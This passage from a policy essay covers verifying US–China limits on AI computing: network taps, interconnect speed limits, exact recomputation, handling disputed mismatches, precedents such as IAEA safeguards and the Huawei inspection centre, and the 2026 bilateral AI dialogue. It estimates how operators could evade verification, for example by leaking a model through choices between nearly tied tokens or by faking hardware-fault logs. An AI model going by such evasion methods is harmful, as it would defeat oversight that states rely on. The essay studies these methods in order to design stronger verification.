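One reader of Cankaya's draft feared that the slowdown from making every computation repeatable would push serious work onto unmonitored chips. Cankaya pointed to DeepSeek's deterministic software, and the reader accepted this answer for inference but not for training.

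### Training traffic

When a model answers questions, the data entering and leaving its group of chips is mostly text and files. Training sends far more data between groups, so the verifier would have to treat the whole cluster as one group or tap the very fast links inside it. A tap can also miss traffic at lower levels of the network. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* explains that taps on all the links between racks would miss the traffic inside each rack.

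The verifier could reduce the volume by sampling these links at random moments that the prover can't predict. Engineers still have to show that splitters work on such fast links under realistic conditions, since each splitter removes some of the light. Cankaya suggests the same method for links between data centres, but expects larger clusters will probably make multi-site training unnecessary. The Oxford study assumes the opposite, and Google already trains across several data centres, so an agreement could hardly leave out the links between them.

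A simpler option is to limit the speed of the links between small groups of chips so that the groups can run AI models but not train them together. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* reports experiments in which such limits distinguished running models from training them. If a rack could send only 10 megabytes a second, sending an update for a model with a trillion 8-bit weights would take about 28 hours. But the limit would be less effective against training methods that exchange updates rarely and in compressed form, like the one used for INTELLECT-1.

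Governments could begin by monitoring inference and testing finished models, as Cankaya suggests. They would then learn about a forbidden training run only after it had produced a model.

### Parts that nobody has built

Cankaya and colleagues have not built their tap, only simulated it in software. The simulation handled about 39 megabits a second, while one typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits, over 2,500 times as much. Other researchers have cleaned up traffic at full speed with a reprogrammed network switch, but a treaty would probably need a simpler device with its logic fixed in hardware. The designers also have to work out how to supply power to the evaluation room and load data into it without letting information leak.

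The largest known leak is through the choice between nearly tied tokens in the models' answers. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that, if reruns tolerate small rounding differences, a fully used cluster of 200,000 GPUs could leak about 40 megabits a second this way, enough to copy out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. Exact recomputation would stop most of this leak, so the security of the taps depends heavily on solving the rounding problem.

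Two companies have started building or testing verification systems. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes the engineering firm's own pilot, which combines network taps with the DiFR recomputation method on a rack of NVIDIA H200s. According to *Fides*, an open-source software testbed for such taps, Amodo rated only four of the 17 engineering tasks for this approach as active. Lucid Computing is testing verification methods on H100 servers. A government-funded team tries to defeat these methods and publishes the results, including the failures.

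## Standards, disputes and agreements between governments

With Cankaya's low-trust design, two governments can learn that a check has failed, but they have to agree on what happens next. They also have to decide who writes the specifications, who keeps the reference values and signing keys, and who may inspect a data centre. Better equipment won't settle these questions, because each answer gives one party some power over another's computers.

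### Who writes the specifications and holds the keys

The joint AI committee of ISO and IEC, two international standards bodies, could develop a common specification. An American organisation runs the committee's secretariat, and its first meeting was in Beijing in 2018. Each member country has one vote. A draft needs the support of two-thirds of the participating members that vote, and fails if more than a quarter of all votes are against it, so neither the United States nor China can impose a standard alone. But companies supply many of the experts who write the drafts, and those experts can favour their employers' products, for example by writing a kernel contract that allows NVIDIA's number formats but not Huawei's HiF8.

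A government can also use a standard to put foreign companies at a disadvantage. In 2003 China announced that wireless equipment sold there would have to use a Chinese security standard called WAPI. It gave the encryption algorithm only to a few Chinese companies, so foreign manufacturers would have had to work with a Chinese competitor. China suspended the requirement in 2004 after American protests. To prevent this, an AI agreement could require standards to be published in enough detail for anyone to build compliant equipment.

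Whoever controls the keys and reference values can make a compliant machine fail verification, so governments could require several signatures before anyone withdraws a certificate or changes the list of approved hashes. For example, if the United States, China and three other countries each held one key, and every change needed three signatures, neither the United States nor China could withdraw the other's certificates unless two of the other three countries agreed.

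Britain's experience with Huawei shows how much inspectors can learn when a company cooperates. From 2010 Huawei paid for a centre in Banbury where staff with British security clearance examined the source code of its telecoms equipment. In 2018 the centre's oversight board could offer only limited assurance, partly because staff couldn't confirm that the code they examined matched the software in British networks. In 2020 American export restrictions forced Huawei to change its chip supply and helped to end the inspection arrangement. British officials concluded that they could no longer manage the risk, and the government ordered operators to remove Huawei's 5G equipment by the end of 2027.

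### A disputed answer from an Ascend cluster

Suppose the regulator picks a request that the company served a month ago and reruns it on its own Ascend 950 chips under the recorded conditions. The hash of the new answer doesn't match the company's commitment, so the regulator asks for the original answer. If the company can't produce one that fits the hash, it has broken its duty to keep records, whether or not the difference in chips caused the mismatch. In this case the company does produce one, and it differs from the regulator's answer from the 212th token onwards.

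The regulator should first repeat the run on a second machine, since its own chip may be faulty. If the mismatch remains, there are four main explanations.

| Possible cause | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Software bug | The mismatch returns under a condition that nobody recorded, such as a certain mix of requests in the batch | The software gives the same bits under every condition that testers try |
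| Unrecorded software update | The previous or next version reproduces the original answer | No released version reproduces it |
| Hardware fault | Only one chip reproduces the answer, or its log shows memory errors at the time | Mismatches occur on many chips but only for certain customers |
| False claim | A cheaper or unapproved model reproduces the answer | The approved model reproduces it on the original chip while the regulator watches |

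The company must name the version and batch size it believes it used before anyone tests them. If it could try five versions and 64 batch sizes, it would have 320 chances to find a match, and an answer with one nearly tied token tampered with would probably match at least one combination. Comparing the model's scores as well as its text would make an accidental match much less likely.

Even when a company is honest, some mismatches will never be explained. A stray particle can flip one bit in a chip's memory, and no later run will reproduce the result. The company also controls the error logs, so it could fake a record of a hardware fault.

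The regulator therefore can't punish every mismatch. Suppose it checks 3,200 records a month and honest faults spoil one record in 1,000. An honest company would have at least one mismatch in 96% of months, and a company that also falsified one record in 1,000 would have at least one in 99.8%. If the regulator fined any company with a mismatch, it would fine the honest company almost as often as the dishonest one. The honest company would also have a reason to delay security updates, because any update could cause an error in its records.

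Ignoring mismatches would also fail, because cheats would never be caught. Even a fixed allowance of, say, three mismatches a month would let a cheat cause that many without penalty.

Investigating mismatches separates honest companies from cheats much better. Suppose investigators can explain 95% of honest mismatches but none caused by false records, and the regulator acts only after two unexplained mismatches in a month. An honest company would then face action in about 1% of months, or once in seven years on average, while the cheat would face it in about 85%. This assumes that mismatches occur independently, but a single bug can spoil hundreds of records, so the regulator should count those as one event once the company has shown that the bug caused them.

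The investigation can begin with the least sensitive information and ask for more only if the mismatch remains unexplained:

1. The regulator notifies the company, which must preserve all its records from that day.
2. Within a few days, the company hands over the chip's error logs and names any correction to the recorded conditions.
3. The company reruns the request on the original chip while the regulator watches.
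4. The company gives its private kernels and the rest of the batch to an independent laboratory, which reports only the cause.
5. Inspectors visit the data centre, and the regulator can suspend the service until they finish.

Each step needs a deadline, or a cheat could delay until the evidence had gone. Missing a deadline should count as an unexplained mismatch.

A regulator can enforce these steps through its power over the company's licence, but no one has that power over two rival states. Under the arms treaties of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union set up a permanent commission to discuss suspected violations in private. It settled some questions but couldn't compel an answer. In 1983, American intelligence found a large radar near Krasnoyarsk that appeared to break one of the treaties, and the Soviet government admitted the violation only in 1989. Six years would be far too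 long for a dispute about frontier AI models, which become outdated much faster than radars. An AI agreement would have to state in advance what the government that raised a dispute may do if it isn't resolved by its deadline, such as suspending its own obligations.

### What governments already recognise across borders

Three existing systems show what governments are willing to accept from one another.

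| System | What members accept from abroad | China's part |
|---|---|---|
| Common Criteria | Certificates for the security of computer products | Not a member |
| IECEE CB Scheme | Test reports on the safety of electrical products | Member, as is the United States |
| IAEA safeguards | The findings of international inspectors | Member, and offers some civilian sites for inspection |

Under the Common Criteria arrangement, a licensed laboratory examines a product against a published standard and a government body certifies the result. About 30 governments recognise the certificates. China uses a national version of the same standard but does not belong to the arrangement, so members don't have to accept its certificates. Chinese companies can still apply to member countries for certification, and Spain certified Huawei's 5G base station software in 2020.

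The arrangement would give rivals a weak basis for checking each other's AI chips. Members generally have to recognise only certificates from the lower levels of scrutiny, and they may refuse any certificate for a product that will protect classified information. Each certificate also covers only particular versions of a product, and AI companies update their software often.

The CB Scheme includes both the United States and China because less is at stake. A manufacturer can have a kettle tested in one country and use the report to get approval in another, and each country can declare where its own rules differ. If a report is wrong, the national authority can test the kettle again. But product testing can also become part of the rivalry. In May 2025 the US Federal Communications Commission voted to stop recognising tests of electronic equipment for the American market by laboratories that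 China or other designated adversaries own or control.

Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check how countries use nuclear material. States without nuclear weapons that have joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty must declare all their nuclear material. The United States and China have nuclear weapons, so they choose which civilian sites to open to inspection. The strictest rules therefore apply to countries with less military power, whereas an AI agreement between the United States and China would have to apply strict rules to the two leading powers themselves.

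The International Atomic Energy Agency has long experience with ambiguous results. It treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as enough for a bomb. If a plant handles 8,000 kilograms a year and measures it to within 1%, its total could be off by 80 kilograms without any theft. Inspectors can't accuse the operator over every discrepancy, so they also use seals, cameras and unannounced visits.

In 2003 inspectors found traces of highly enriched uranium at Natanz in Iran. Iran said the traces came from contaminated parts it had bought abroad. Two years later Pakistan supplied similar parts for comparison, and the analysis supported Iran's explanation for most of the traces. By then, investigating the traces had also uncovered enrichment experiments that Iran had concealed, so they were worth pursuing even though they did not prove that Iran had a bomb programme.

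Certificates and test reports could help governments agree on what an Ascend or NVIDIA kernel should compute. The United States and China would need inspectors, from an international agency or from each other, to find out what a data centre used the kernel for.

### Reasons to keep systems opaque

Governments have serious reasons to refuse inspection. An attacker could use a register of accelerators and their locations to choose targets, and a record of software versions to find machines that still have a known flaw. A sudden rise in a military cluster's workload might reveal that an operation is about to start. China, which has far fewer accelerators than the United States, may also prefer American planners to be unsure how many it has.

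Using different designs offers some protection against shared failures. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. If every AI data centre used the same network tap or the same root of trust, one flaw could affect all of them. This protection doesn't require the designs to be secret. Two manufacturers can build taps to the same public specification with different circuits and software, and outsiders can examine both.

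Governments also fear that a foreign standard will be used to pressure them once they depend on it, as WAPI might have been. Public specifications and shared control of keys reduce this risk but don't remove it, because the country with the largest market can still threaten to change its rules.

A register could expose smaller data centres as targets, but it would reveal little about where larger ones are, because satellites can already find most of those that use more than 10 megawatts. Princeton researchers proposed a partial solution for nuclear sites in 2019. Each state would hand over a cryptographic commitment to its full list at the start, then reveal the entries in stages as trust grew.

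A limit on AI development would mean little if verifiers didn't know how many accelerators there are and which models they run, so secrecy about those facts is the hardest to defend. The easiest to defend is secrecy about details a verifier doesn't need, such as the text of customers' conversations.

### What a military exemption would leave unchecked

Governments often exempt their armed forces from rules on AI. The European Union's AI Act, for example, excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. A similar exemption in an agreement on computing could be very large, because armed forces use the same accelerators as everyone else. The Pentagon also buys cloud services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, so a military workload may run in a commercial data centre.

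Epoch AI and Stanford HAI estimate that China has about 2 million H100-equivalents, including smuggled chips, and the United States about 12 million. If each side could exempt 5% of its accelerators from verification, China could exempt about 100,000 and the United States about 600,000. At 40% of peak 8-bit speed, China's exempt chips could perform 10^26 operations, the threshold in California's law, in about 15 days, and the American chips could do so in about two and a half days. Exempting equal percentages would therefore give the United States six times as much unchecked computing, while exempting equal numbers of chips would leave a far larger share of China's total unchecked.

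An officer could carry a model out of the exempt site in a pocket, since a trillion 8-bit weights fit on a one-terabyte drive. Civilian data centres could then run a copy, though the checks there might catch it if they allowed only approved models. The exempt site could also keep running a model that the agreement had banned.

Nuclear safeguards contain a similar exemption. A state without nuclear weapons may withdraw nuclear material from inspection for a permitted military use, such as powering a submarine. It must keep the IAEA informed of the total amount and composition of that material, but need not reveal military secrets. An AI agreement could likewise limit the number of exempt accelerators. A site with 100,000 H100s uses roughly 100 megawatts, so satellites could help show whether such a site had grown well beyond its limit.

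The Chemical Weapons Convention, which both countries have joined, goes further and allows inspections at military sites. Under its rules for "managed access", the host may cover equipment and remove sensitive papers, but it must make every reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' concerns in other ways. Any member can demand an inspection of a suspected site in another member state, but none did so in the convention's first 25 years, so governments may be reluctant to use such a right even after agreeing to it.

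### The US–China dialogue

The United States and China have begun to discuss AI, but neither has publicly proposed procedures of this kind. China's commerce ministry said the two sides held their first AI dialogue during trade talks in September 2026, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). During President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington later that month, they agreed to continue the dialogue, set up a channel for reporting incidents and speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

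The U.S. and Chinese statements are nearly identical except for the name of the technology. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" about the technology's dangers and advantages, with another exchange "by November 2026", and "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". China's State Council called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", wrote "AI" wherever the American text has "SI", and said the next exchange would be "in November 2026".

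The White House said that both leaders had chosen the term "super intelligence", but the Chinese text doesn't use it. The two texts probably cover the same technology, because "super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI. The difference matters little in an agreement to talk, but if a treaty limited "super intelligence", each side could dispute whether a particular model counted.

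Before the leaders met again in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the dialogue to include sharing of testing methods and a direct channel for reporting serious incidents (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). He also wanted to discuss pre-release checks on advanced systems, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). China's public summary did not list these topics. Neither government had said who would staff the channel, which incidents it would cover or what either side should do after an alert.

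Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI's safety risks and keep the technology under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Trump told NBC that both leaders favoured "at least minimum guardrails" but that "we didn't get into the definition" (BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). He also rejected global regulation of AI that day (Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026).

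Bessent later described a more specific result in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), saying both sides agreed that nobody should launch a major military operation without human involvement. Xinhua's account of the meeting mentions human control of AI in general but not military decisions. By early December, neither government appeared to have published an account of a separate November session of the AI dialogue or any rules for the incident channel.

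Neither government's public description of the agenda includes verification. Sharing testing methods comes closest, but those tests measure how a model behaves and wouldn't reveal which model a rival's data centre is running. The military undertaking would be especially hard to verify because it concerns the systems that governments are most likely to exempt from inspection. Even a complete log showing that an officer approved an attack would not show that the officer had time to consider the decision.

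Some American specialists think a treaty is the wrong goal for now. James Lewis, who has negotiated with China, was asked at a Brookings Institution event in October whether arms control was a suitable framework, and replied, "The short answer is no." China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) reports that Lewis cited different views of the risks and a lack of necessary data, and considered standards and guidelines more realistic. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggested that the governments start by sharing limited information about incidents. Both ideas could prepare for verification, since governments that agreed on how to record a model's hardware and software would have part of what they need to investigate a failed check.

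The incident channel could also carry the first notice of a failed check, if the governments gave it technical staff and deadlines. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, with tariff reductions and the future of their trade truce still to settle.
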